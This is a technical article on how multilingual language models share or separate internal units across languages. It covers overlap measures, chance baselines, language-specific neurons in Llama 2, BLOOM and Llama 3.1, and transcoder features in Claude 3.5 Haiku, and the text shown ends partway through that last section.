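# Shared and language-specific units in multilingual language models: overlap across layers and what it implies about capacity

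## Units, layers and how overlap between languages is measured

A multilingual language model is a neural network that reads and writes many languages with one set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Only some of its internal components respond strongly to any given text, and researchers can record which ones. If two languages activate mostly the same components, the model may be storing some knowledge or skill once and using it for both. If they activate different components, each language takes up a separate part of the model's capacity, which is the limited amount a model of a given size can store. Researchers measure overlap partly to learn how languages divide that capacity. Many studies find the most overlap in the middle of the network, though the result depends heavily on how they measure it.

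The question of which parts of a model are shared between languages goes back to multilingual BERT, which Google trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. Its training included no paired translations, no language markers, and no objective that pushed a sentence and its translation towards similar internal states. Skills still transferred between languages. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) trained it further to label parts of speech in Urdu, which uses Arabic script. It then labelled Hindi text, in Devanagari script, with 91% accuracy, without any training on labelled Hindi. The same procedure reached only 49% from English to Japanese. *Beto, Bentz, Becas* (Wu and Dredze, 2019) tested the model on five tasks and 39 languages and found it competitive with the best published transfer methods on each task. Something inside the model had to be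 common to these languages. An early answer, in *First Align, then Predict* (2021), was that one part of the network aligns the languages and another, largely independent of language, performs the task.

### Neurons, learned features and experts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Multilingual BERT has 12 layers, and most recent models have several dozen. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from other tokens into the current one, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream, which every later layer takes as input. After the last layer, the model converts that total into a prediction of the next token or,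 in BERT, of a missing one.

Most of the counting happens in the feed-forward block. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, write it as

h = f(x W₁) W₂

The token's vector, x, has d numbers. The matrix W₁ expands it to 4d numbers, f pushes negative values to zero or close to it, and W₂ compresses the result back to d numbers. Each of the 4d middle numbers is one neuron. Llama models and many others multiply these middle values by a second expansion of x before compressing them, but Tang and colleagues measure a neuron's activation before this multiplication, at f(x W₁). By their count, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has about 352,000 neurons and the 70-billion version about 2.29 million.

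A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because networks store more features than they have neurons (the superposition hypothesis), so some researchers prefer to count learned features. To find these they train a second, sparse model on the first model's activity. The sparse autoencoder of Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, takes the residual-stream vector x at one layer and computes

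z = W_enc x + b_enc
f = ReLU(TopK(z, 128))
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The autoencoder expands x to four times its length, keeps the 128 largest values, sets any negative ones to zero, and reconstructs x from what is left. Training adjusts the matrices until x̂ is close to x. At most 128 of the roughly 8,000 to 12,000 entries can be nonzero at once, so each entry tends to respond to something fairly narrow. The learned feature is the direction in the model's activations that represents this, given by the entry's column in W_dec. A transcoder is similar, but it reconstructs a block's output from its input.

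Experts are much coarser units than neurons. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines models including Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts in each of 48 layers and uses eight per token. An expert contains many neurons, so two languages can share an expert but rely on different neurons inside it. An overlap of 0.4 between sets of experts is therefore not equivalent to an overlap of 0.4 between sets of neurons.

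### From text to a number

Whatever the unit, the measurement runs through the same steps.

1. Choose texts in each language. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language. Others use parallel text, the same content in translation.
2. Run the texts through the model and record the activity of every unit at every token.
3. Decide what counts as active. For a neuron this is often any value above zero; for a feature of the autoencoder just described, a positive value among the 128 that survive; for an expert, selection by the router.
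4. For each language and each layer, collect the units that pass the test into a set.
5. Compare the sets.

For the last step the usual measure is intersection over union, also called Jaccard similarity. If A and B are the sets for two languages,

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of units active in both languages divided by the number active in either. It runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical sets), and the order of the languages makes no difference.

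Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, use a one-sided version instead:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |B|

Overlap between languages A and B can be measured as the fraction of B's units that A also has, but the result can change if A and B are swapped. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) reports that Dutch and Afrikaans share 250 language-specific neurons in Llama 3.1, which is 76.5% of the Dutch set but 59.0% of the Afrikaans set. These percentages imply sets of about 327 and 424 neurons, so the intersection over union is 250 / (327 + 424 − 250), or 0.50. The overlap for this pair is therefore 0.77, 0.59 or 0.50, depending on the denominator.

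Intersection over union is also hard to interpret when the sets differ in size, because it can never exceed the smaller set's size divided by the larger's. If one language has 1,000 active units and another has 250, all of them among the 1,000, the score is 0.25 even though the second language has no units of its own. This problem affects the results of Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, which compares individual weights, a finer unit than neurons. They identified the weights that matter for mathematics in four languages and were surprised to find that in many layers Hindi overlapped more with German and French than with English. English also had the largest set of mathematical weights, which enlarges the union and lowers the score. They offer a second explanation, that the non-English languages share a region of the model that English does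 not use. Cutting every language's set to the same size would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### How much overlap chance produces

Two sets picked at random also overlap, and the larger they are the more they do so. Suppose a layer has N units and each of two languages activates a fraction p of them, independently of the other. A given unit is active in the first language with probability p and in both with probability p². The expected number active in both is Np². The number active in either is the sum of the two sets less the part counted twice, N(2p − p²). Dividing one by the other gives

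chance overlap ≈ p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

In a layer of 10,000 units this works out as follows.

| Units active in each language | Active in both, by chance | Active in either | Chance overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 975 | 0.026 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 3,600 | 0.111 |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 | 0.333 |
| 9,000 | 8,100 | 9,900 | 0.818 |

Increasing the number of active units from 500 to 5,000 multiplies the raw overlap score by thirteen, even if the languages share no units beyond chance. If a model's middle layers had more active units than its other layers, a plot of raw overlap by layer would therefore rise in the middle and fall at both ends, the shape that people tend to read as evidence of a shared core.

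Ecologists met the same difficulty when they asked whether two bird species live on the same islands more often than expected by chance. In *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) proved that the expected score under independence is p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂), or p / (2 − p) when the two fractions are equal. This is exact, given a convention for the case where both sets are empty. They propose subtracting the expected score from the observed one. For example, if one layer has 500 active units per language and a measured overlap of 0.20, and another has 5,000 active units and a measured overlap of 0.40, the excess is 0.17 in the first layer and only 0.07 in the second, even though the second has twice the measured overlap.

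Some newer work on language models reports such reference points. Zheng and colleagues took the 128 most-used experts per language out of the 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The formula gives a floor of about 0.0105 for sets of that size, and their random baseline was 0.011. They also looked for a realistic ceiling by comparing languages with themselves. Two halves of the same data in one language overlapped at 0.95, but Swahili on two different benchmarks overlapped at only 0.77, and Bengali at 0.67. A change of subject matter alone therefore lowers overlap considerably. Spanish and French scored 0.741, about as close to each other as Swahili was to itself across benchmarks. English and Chinese scored 0.243, which is still more than twenty times the floor. Shomali and colleagues compared similarity at each layer with a random baseline and found that it stayed well above the baseline through the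 middle of the network but not in the first and last few layers. That is better evidence for a middle peak than a raw curve would be, at least for weights that matter in mathematics.

The independence formula treats all units as equally likely to fire, but some real units respond to almost any text because they track, say, punctuation or position in the passage. In the earlier example of a layer with 500 active units per language, suppose that 200 are of this kind and are active in both languages. The other 300 are drawn at random from the remaining 9,800, so the two languages share about 9 of those. The intersection is then 209 and the union 791, for a score of 0.26. This is ten times the 0.026 in the table, even though the two texts share no content.

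Researchers use unrelated text as a baseline to account for units that fire on everything and for layers where many units are active. They measure the overlap between an English passage and its French translation, then between the English passage and a French passage about something else. Both effects are present in both comparisons, so if the translations score 0.45 and the unrelated passages 0.26, the remaining 0.19 is overlap that comes with the shared content. *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of preliminary lab notes from the AI company Anthropic, used unrelated English and French sentences as its baseline. Unrelated sentences that opened paragraphs overlapped more than unrelated sentences that closed them, so the unrelated passages have to match the translated ones in position as well as in language.

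Subtracting this baseline suits a study of shared meaning better than a study of capacity. A unit that fires on every sentence in every language doesn't count toward the corrected score, even though it is part of the model that all the languages share.

### Choices that move the number

The threshold is the most obvious choice. Counting a neuron as active when its value exceeds zero throws away both the size of the value and anything below zero, where the activation functions of current models still let small signals through. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares whole distributions instead. For each neuron and each pair of languages it computes the area that the two distributions of activation values have in common,

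S = ∫ min(p₁(v), p₂(v)) dv

which is 1 when the distributions coincide and 0 when they never take the same values. Two languages can switch a neuron on equally often and still score near 0. The difference has practical consequences. In Llama-3.1-8B, two methods based on on/off counts each picked out a set of English neurons, and overwriting those neurons with their average value in other languages did no measurable damage to the model's English. Overwriting the English neurons that the distribution method found raised the model's loss on English Wikipedia by 1.47, a large amount.

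The rule for selecting units matters as much. Many studies count only language-specific neurons, which Tang and colleagues select with an entropy score that favours neurons active in one or two languages, so the sets overlap little by construction. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) found much lower overlap among neurons selected by this score than among those selected by a simpler baseline rule. Languages can therefore still share many of their active neurons when their language-specific sets overlap little. Zhao and colleagues use the term "language-specific" more loosely. They include a neuron if switching it off changes the layer's output by more than a set amount on every document in the language, regardless of what it does in other languages. They also count rows and columns of the attention matrices as neurons.

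Some researchers avoid thresholds and take a fixed number of top-ranked units. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, ranked the neurons of BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, by how well each one predicts that a sentence contains a given concept, such as "earthquake". They kept the top 500 per language and found that any two languages shared about a sixth of them. Because the sets are the same size, the one-sided measure gives the same result whichever language comes first. An overlap of a sixth by that measure is about 0.09 as intersection over union. A fixed count per layer also gives layers of the same width the same chance overlap, so busy layers no longer overlap more by chance. The drawback is that if only 50 neurons in a layer truly respond to the concept, the other 450 selected hardly respond to it.

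Overlap can be measured on single tokens or whole texts. Bogdanov and Huang compare features at individual token positions, where at most 128 can be active. Riemenschneider and Frank take each neuron's highest value anywhere in the sentence. Pooling over a text makes many more units count as active. A unit that fires at random on 1% of tokens has a 63% chance of firing at least once in 100 tokens. If every unit in a layer behaved this way, the overlap expected by chance would rise from 0.005 for single tokens to 0.46 for a 100-token passage. Longer passages do show more overlap, though Anthropic argues in its notes that spurious activity is not the main reason.

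Parallel text holds the subject constant, unlike unrelated Wikipedia articles, and the Swahili and Bengali figures suggest how much differences in subject can distort measured overlap. But translations also share names, digits and web addresses, so a unit's response to "1945" in both versions does not show that it connects the two languages.

The number of languages tested affects which units count as language-specific and how many count as shared. A neuron that appears specific to Spanish in a test of seven languages may also respond to an eighth, such as Portuguese. If a shared unit must be active in every language tested, the number of units that qualify by chance falls quickly as languages are added. When half of all units are active in each language, a quarter would be active in both of two languages by chance, but fewer than 1% would be active in all of seven.

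### Firing together, working alike, telling languages apart

Even a well-calibrated overlap score measures only whether the same units are active in both languages. It doesn't show whether those units serve the same function in each language, or whether the layer's activity still indicates which language the model is processing.

To test whether a feature does the same job in two languages, researchers have to change its value and measure the effect. Bogdanov and Huang had five models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters solve school mathematics problems in six languages, and kept only the problems that a model solved in all six. They took the learned features active in both of two languages, replaced their values in one language's run with those from the other's, and measured how far the model's prediction of the next token shifted. If the features are interchangeable, the prediction should shift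 little. They also trained a second autoencoder on the same layers, with an added reward for activating similar features on the same problem in every language. This raised the geometric similarity between languages at nearly every layer of every model. In the two Qwen models, the swaps also became less disruptive, per shared feature, at all 25 layers tested. In Llama-3.2-3B they did so at 7 of 17 layers. In Gemma-3-4B they did so at none of 16, and the features became, if anything, less interchangeable even though similarity between languages rose.

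In the same experiment, overlap varied widely between models of about the same size. With the ordinary autoencoder, two languages shared 87–96% of their active features in Gemma and 4–6% in Llama, where chance would give about 1%. The measured overlap also depends on the autoencoder. In Phi-3-mini, it was 1–17% with the ordinary version and 9–39% with the second.

Ablation, or switching units off to see what the model loses, is the more common intervention, and it also needs care. When Shomali and colleagues zeroed a very small set of mathematical weights in Qwen3 4B, its score on English mathematics problems went up. The weights had affected how the model formatted its answers.

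Intersection over union does not measure whether the language can be identified from the activations. If two languages activate exactly the same neurons, one always weakly and the other always strongly, their intersection over union is 1, but the activation values still identify the language every time. Multilingual BERT behaved somewhat like this. Pires and colleagues averaged the difference between the vectors of English sentences and those of their German translations, then added that average to each English vector. In all but the bottom layers, the nearest German sentence was the correct translation more than half the time. The two languages had a common structure, and a roughly constant shift between them distinguished one from the other. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) likewise found strong language-specific information in multilingual BERT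 alongside its cross-lingual representation.

Researchers usually test whether a layer encodes the language of the input by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the language from the layer's activations. Riemenschneider and Frank trained one on a single randomly chosen token per sentence at each layer of BLOOM-560M. Late in the model's training, the probe's accuracy was 57% in the first layer, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then rose again. Overlap between concept neurons was highest in layers 10 to 17, so high overlap only partly coincides with falling probe accuracy. A lack of language-specific neurons is also inconclusive. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) found very few or none for English, French, German and Turkish in ParsBERT, a model trained on Persian. It leaves open whether the model encodes the identity of these languages only weakly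 or spreads that information over neurons that the languages share.

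## Language-specific neurons in Llama 2, BLOOM and Llama 3.1

Most counts of language-specific neurons follow a method that Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. They scored every neuron in a model by how unevenly it responds to seven languages (English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese) and kept the most uneven 1%. They mainly studied Llama 2, a family of Meta models trained on about 90% English data, and BLOOM, an open model trained on a much more even mix of languages. In Llama 2, the selected neurons cluster near the two ends of the network and are scarce in between, as expected if languages share the middle layers. Results from later models and scoring methods differ from this pattern in several ways.

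### An entropy score for every neuron

For each neuron, Tang and colleagues recorded the fraction of tokens in each language on which its activation exceeded zero. Call these fractions p₁ to p₇. They divided each one by the sum of all seven, so that the results q₁ to q₇ add up to one, and computed

LAPE = −Σ qₖ ln qₖ

The name stands for language activation probability entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a total is spread over its categories. It is 0 for a neuron that responds to only one language and ln 7 (about 1.95) for one that responds equally often to all seven.

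If a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens and 2% of the tokens in each of the six other languages, these fractions add up to 0.72. French therefore gets a share of 0.833 and every other language gets 0.028. The French term adds 0.15 to the entropy and the other six add 0.10 each, for a score of 0.75. The same calculation gives the following scores for some other neurons.

| Share of tokens on which the neuron is active | Score |
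|---|---|
| 60% in French, 2% in the other six | 0.75 |
| 60% in French and Spanish, 2% in the other five | 1.03 |
| 2% in English, 60% in the other six | 1.82 |
| 60% in all seven | 1.95 |

A neuron that is active 2% of the time in English and 60% of the time in every other language separates English from the rest by the same margin as the French neuron separates French. Its score is still close to the maximum, so the method is likely to miss it.

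Dividing by the sum also discards the overall level of activity. A neuron active on 0.6% of French tokens and 0.02% of the rest would also score 0.75, although it hardly ever fires. Tang and colleagues therefore require at least one of a neuron's seven fractions to exceed a threshold, the 95th percentile of all such fractions in the model. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 the threshold was 0.515, so a selected neuron is active on more than half of the tokens in at least one language. It counts towards every language in which it exceeds the threshold, so it can be "specific" to two or three at once.

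They also tried a simpler rule, counting a neuron as specific to a language if it was active on more than 95% of that language's tokens. Switching off those neurons produced no clear pattern by language, presumably because a neuron that active in one language is often just as active in others.

### Llama 2 and BLOOM, layer by layer

In Llama 2 70B, the rule selected about 23,000 neurons. Of these, 836 count towards English and between 4,980 and 6,154 towards each of the other six languages. The seven counts add up to 34,527, so each selected neuron counts towards about 1.5 languages on average.

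Layer 2 of the 80 has about 7,000 language-specific neurons, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and each of the last four has more than 1,000. These figures are sums over languages, so a neuron specific to two languages counts twice. The rise towards the top starts well before the last four layers, and layers 48 to 80 hold nearly two thirds of the total. The first four layers hold about a quarter.

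Tang and colleagues compared this profile with how similar each layer's vectors were for the same question in different languages. Similarity rose quickly in the first layers, peaked, and then declined, roughly the reverse of the neuron counts. They infer that the bottom layers convert each language into a common form and the top layers convert the result back into the words of one language.

BLOOM fits only the second half of that account. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the published counts of language-specific neurons for six languages (BLOOM had no Japanese in training) add up to 6,070. The first 20 of its 30 layers contain 74 of these, and the last three contain almost three quarters. If BLOOM's bottom layers convert languages into a common form, they do so without neurons that this score detects.

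Tang and colleagues suggest that the English count is small because a language that dominates training needs few neurons of its own. The BLOOM counts partly support this. English made up a third of BLOOM's training data and has 445 neurons, while Indonesian made up 1.4% and has 2,823. But Vietnamese made up 3% and has only 551, so the amount of training text cannot be the whole explanation.

### Switching the neurons off

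To test whether the neurons matter, Tang and colleagues set them to zero, one language at a time. On Wikipedia text, the model's predictions got worse mainly in the language whose neurons were zeroed. They then had Llama 2 70B answer open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. Four of the languages show the same pattern.

| Neurons switched off | Chinese answers | Japanese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
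|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Performance in each language drops most when that language's own neurons are removed, and removing random neurons makes little difference. However, removing the Spanish neurons hurts French almost as much as removing the French ones. Removing either the Chinese or the Japanese neurons also hurts the other language, and the two share about 25% of their neurons. With its Simplified Chinese neurons off, the model answered one question in a mixture of Traditional characters and English, which suggests that some of these neurons may be specific to the script rather than the language.

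Tang and colleagues also tested the opposite intervention, raising the activations of language-specific neurons. Llama 2 often answers non-English questions in English, and replied in Indonesian to only 40% of Indonesian questions. That share rose to 99% when they raised the Indonesian neurons' activations to their average on Indonesian text.

### What a fixed 1% leaves open

The total is 23,000 because the rule selects 1% of the model's 2.29 million neurons. The total would be the same if every neuron responded almost identically to every language, or if each language had an entirely separate set of neurons. The profile therefore shows where the most selective neurons are, but not how much of the model's capacity is specific to one language.

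The other 99% of neurons are not necessarily shared. A neuron just above the cutoff may be almost as selective as one just below it. Others may respond to three languages out of seven, or to a single language but too rarely to meet the activity minimum. The scarcity of selected neurons in layers 5 to 47 is compatible with a large shared core, but it doesn't measure how many neurons are shared.

A language's neuron count also depends on which other languages are tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model from Meta, the lowest 1% is 4,587 neurons. A test with Tang and colleagues' seven languages assigned 822 of them to French. *Language Arithmetics*, which tested 21 languages, including Italian and Portuguese, found 269 French neurons in the same model. The two tests also used different text and slightly different assignment methods, so the choice of languages may not explain the whole drop. The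 neuron counts for the 21 languages add up to 10,074. If the pool is again 4,587 neurons, each "language-specific" neuron is assigned to 2.2 languages on average.

A further problem is that the activity minimum is the same for every layer, although some layers are more active than others. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the average neuron is above zero on 38% of tokens in the first layer, 16% in layer 17 and 48% in the last layer. More neurons can clear a minimum near one half in a more active layer, which may exaggerate both ends of a U-shaped profile. Differences in activity cannot explain the whole profile, because the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B is the most active but has only 177 selected neurons, compared with 691 three layers earlier.

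### The later profile of Llama 3.1

*Language Arithmetics* applied the entropy score to Llama-3.1-8B in 2025 and found language-specific neurons concentrated in layers 17 to 28 of the 32, counting from 0, with a peak at layers 27 and 28. Layers 0 to 15 have few, with small increases around layers 3–4 and 8–9. The other three models in the study, Mistral-Nemo and two sizes of Aya Expanse, also have most of their language-specific neurons in the later layers.

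The seven-language test of Llama-3.1-8B used different text and gives almost the same profile. In its published counts, layers 17 to 28 hold 69% of the neurons that the entropy score selects, and the first five layers hold 4%. Its text describes the distribution as U-shaped, but the early peak is very small. BLOOM has no early cluster either, so Llama 2 looks like the exception. *Language Arithmetics* suggests that differences in architecture or training data are the cause, but does not test either.

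The late position of the language-specific neurons is consistent with a role in generating text. The same study converted each layer's vectors directly into words, as if that layer were the last, to see which language the words were in. In Llama 3.1 and Mistral-Nemo, words in the target language appeared mostly in layers 25 to 30.

The number of language-specific neurons again varies widely by language. Tibetan has 1,492, Hindi 781 and Chinese 681, while German has 284 and English 61. *Language Arithmetics* links the high counts to non-Latin scripts, though Maltese, which uses the Latin alphabet, has 617, more than Korean, Arabic or Russian.

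### Whether related languages share more

If language-specific neurons handle vocabulary and grammar, related languages should share more of them, and in Llama 3.1 they do. *Language Arithmetics* identifies 420 such neurons for Swedish and 431 for Danish, with 290 common to both, an intersection over union of about 0.52. Languages in non-Latin scripts share few of these neurons with languages in Latin script.

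Zhao and colleagues found a similar result when they selected neurons by their effect on a layer's output. In Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama 2, and in Mistral 7B, languages they group as one family, such as Spanish, French and English, shared more neurons than unrelated languages did. BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions, had much less overlap between languages in general.

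When Zhao and colleagues switched off the neurons specific to one language in Vicuna, about 0.13% of the total, the model's average score for summarising text in that language fell from 26.6 to 0.37. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons had no effect. Switching off only the language-specific neurons in the first eight of Vicuna's 32 layers lowered reading comprehension scores by 7.9 points in non-English languages and 0.5 points in English. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the early layers turn a question into a form close to English, the middle layers solve it in that form, and the last layers translate the answer back.

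About 0.02% of all neurons in the model were selected for every language. Zhao and colleagues tested whether these are general-purpose neurons, needed for any text, by leaving them on in Mistral and removing only the other selected neurons. Mathematics scores in languages other than English fell by 7.6 points, compared with 8.0 when they removed all the selected neurons, so the shared neurons contributed little to the drop.

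Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, found no such link between how closely languages are related and how many neurons they share. They gave BLOOMZ-7B the same prompt in ten languages and recorded which neurons had activations above zero at the last token, just before the model answers. For each prompt, they sorted the neurons by whether they were active in all ten languages, some, exactly one, or none. In the upper layers, German shared about as many neurons with Chinese as with French when the task was to name a country's capital. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, German shared more neurons with Russian than with French.

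The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the studies counted different things. *Language Arithmetics* and Zhao and colleagues looked for neurons that respond consistently to a language over a large body of text. Wang and colleagues looked at neurons active on a single token, when the content of the answer probably matters more than the language of the question. They also compared pairs of languages using only neurons active in some but not all of the ten languages. And they used BLOOMZ, where Zhao and colleagues had also found little overlap. The family effect therefore seems to hold for neurons tied to the form of a language, at least in Llama and Mistral models. Testing whether it extends to neurons active while the model answers would require the same measurement on the same model.

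Wang and colleagues found that the task strongly affected how many neurons were active across languages. On the sentence-judgement task, 9.9% of neurons were active in all ten languages, 10.3% in some, 3.1% in one and 76.7% in none. When the task was naming capitals, fewer neurons were active in all languages and more were active in some or one. Almost no neuron stayed in the same category across all the examples of a task. A label such as "French neuron" therefore describes a neuron's average behaviour over many texts, and the neuron can behave quite differently on any one of them.

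The share of neurons active in all ten languages, 9.9%, is far above chance. The study's figures imply that, on average, at most about a fifth of neurons were active in any one language. If activity in each language were independent of activity in the others, almost no neurons would be active in all ten. But the study has no baseline of unrelated prompts, so some of the 9.9% may respond to almost any text.

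Its ablation has the same weakness. Switching off the neurons active in all ten languages cut accuracy on German sentence pairs from 41.8% to 3.5%, while switching off a random 15% of neurons left it at 41.8%. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that shared neurons are crucial, but guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%. A model at 3.5% has probably stopped giving valid answers at all, which suggests general breakdown and is little evidence of what those neurons contribute to understanding German.

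In another condition, they zeroed the neurons that were "not activated" in any language, and English accuracy fell from 53.8% to 36.6%. These neurons had small negative values, which the model was evidently using.

### Comparing whole distributions

The distribution-based method from September 2026 takes those negative values into account. For each neuron, it measures how much the activation distributions overlap for each of the 21 language pairs. It then splits the languages into two groups to minimize the highest overlap between languages in different groups, and assigns the neuron to the smaller group. In Llama-3.1-8B, it keeps the neuron if that highest overlap is at most 0.40, a cutoff taken from the lowest 1% of overlap scores.

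If a neuron's French values overlap by at most 0.3 with those of any other language, while the other six languages overlap heavily with one another, the method separates French from the rest and labels the neuron as French. If French and Spanish overlapped by 0.7 with each other but by less than 0.3 with every other language, it would label the neuron as both French and Spanish. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method labels 2,972 neurons with a single language and 654 with a group of languages.

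To compare these neurons with those from the entropy score, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* disabled each set either by zeroing the neurons or by overwriting them with their average value in the other languages. The table shows how much this increased the model's loss, its prediction error, on Wikipedia text in the disabled neurons' language. "Distribution" includes only neurons specific to one language.

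| Language | Entropy: neurons | Zeroed | Overwritten | Distribution: neurons | Zeroed | Overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 188 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 715 | 0.280 | 0.332 | 27 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| French | 822 | 0.121 | 0.141 | 780 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 619 | 0.066 | 0.075 | 616 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 0.406 | 0.918 | 199 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
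| Indonesian | 1,057 | 0.239 | 0.336 | 915 | 0.419 | 0.605 |
| Japanese | 871 | 1.724 | 2.169 | 247 | 0.834 | 1.596 |

Overwriting the distribution neurons does 4.9 times as much damage per neuron as overwriting the entropy neurons, averaged over the seven languages. On FLORES, a collection of translated sentences, the ratio is 5.4. For zeroing, the same calculation from the figures in the table gives a ratio of about 2.4, and zeroing the distribution neurons does slightly less total damage than zeroing the entropy neurons. About half of the distribution neurons' per-neuron advantage therefore depends on how the researchers disable the neurons.

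One reason to prefer overwriting a neuron to zeroing it is that zeroing typically leaves an English neuron close to its average on English text. Of the 188 English neurons, 70% have a negative average on English text. That average is typically within half a standard deviation of zero, while the average in other languages is about 1.6 standard deviations from the English one.

Overwriting moves each selected neuron by exactly the gap that led to its selection, so the size of the shift alone might cause the large damage. To check this, the researchers moved random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the loss by 0.013 on average, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons.

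Some English neurons have positive values on English text, and others have negative values. The positive ones help the model write English. Overwriting them switched the output from another language into English 96% of the time, about as often as overwriting the 61 neurons identified by the entropy score. For switching from English into another language, overwriting the negative neurons succeeded 75% of the time, the positive neurons 15%, and the entropy neurons 1%. The entropy score rates neurons that are low in English and high in other languages as unspecific, so the low English counts in Llama 2 and BLOOM may be partly due to the score as well as to the dominance of English in training. Nobody has yet rerun those models with the newer method. In Llama 3.1, English still has far fewer single-language neurons than French, Spanish or Indonesian, but about as many as Vietnamese.

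In Chinese, by contrast, only 27 neurons are specific to that language alone, and removing them has no measurable effect. Another 376, or 93% of all the neurons linked to Chinese, are specific to groups of languages that include it, compared with 20% for French and 8% for Indonesian. The largest group, Chinese with Japanese, has 232 neurons, and overwriting them raises the loss by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. Tang and colleagues also found overlap between these two languages in Llama 2, and both studies attribute it to the characters that the writing systems share.

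The new score also changes how the selected neurons are distributed across layers. The last three layers of Llama-3.1-8B contain 38% of the single-language neurons found by the distribution method and 20% of the neurons selected by entropy. Because the distribution method also uses a percentile cutoff, it cannot measure how much of the model is language-specific either.

### From steering to better performance

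Changing the activations of these neurons can change which language a model writes in. *Language Arithmetics* tested this by asking Llama 3.1 simple questions such as "How are you today?" in one language, switching off that language's neurons and adding the average activation of a target language's neurons. With 5% of neurons selected, the model answered in the target language 55% of the time, compared with 43% when activations were replaced rather than added to. It was easiest to make the model answer in high-resource languages such as Chinese and German.

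The evidence that language-specific neurons can make a model better at tasks in a language is less clear. Zhao and colleagues trained only the language-specific neurons of Mistral 7B, using 400 documents per language. Average scores on four tasks rose from 32.7 to 34.9 in Vietnamese and from 15.1 to 16.9 in Swahili, while training the same number of random neurons brought no gain. English scores rose by 3.5 points although none of the documents were in English, which is hard to reconcile with each neuron serving only one language.

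*Language Arithmetics* reports modest gains on translation and question answering from raising the activations of neurons specific to the target language or a related one. Results were mixed on reading comprehension and on natural language inference, which tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another. Some of the largest gains were in Hindi and Urdu. On the inference task, Llama 3.1 started at 29% in Hindi and 13% in Urdu, below the 33% expected from guessing, so part of any improvement there may come from the model producing valid answers more often.

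In *Language-Specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tried replacing the activations of language-specific neurons and fine-tuning the neurons themselves. Both methods brought at best limited improvement on sentence judgement and question answering. *Language Arithmetics* attributes its better results to covering a wider range of languages, adding activations instead of replacing them, and testing without task-specific training, but it did not test these explanations separately.

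## Features active on translated paragraphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Counts of language-specific neurons show where a model treats languages differently, but researchers can also look for what it treats alike by giving it a text and a translation and seeing which units respond to both. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and it was greater than in a smaller model. The researchers also changed the values of some features and showed that these do much the same job in English, French and Chinese. The size of the overlap is harder to interpret, partly because longer texts overlap more.

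### The transcoder and the paragraphs

The units in this study are learned features from a cross-layer transcoder, a second model trained to imitate Haiku's feed-forward blocks. An ordinary transcoder reconstructs the output of a single block. In the cross-layer version, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed output of that layer and every later one. If x_l is the residual stream at layer l, then

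a_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l)
ŷ_l = D_1→l a_1 + D_2→l a_2 + … + D_l→l a_l

Here a_l contains the activations of the features that read from layer l, and ŷ_l is the reconstruction of that layer's feed-forward output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features across all layers, and on average 235 of them are active on a token. Its normalized reconstruction error is about 22%, so counting active features omits some of what the feed-forward blocks do.

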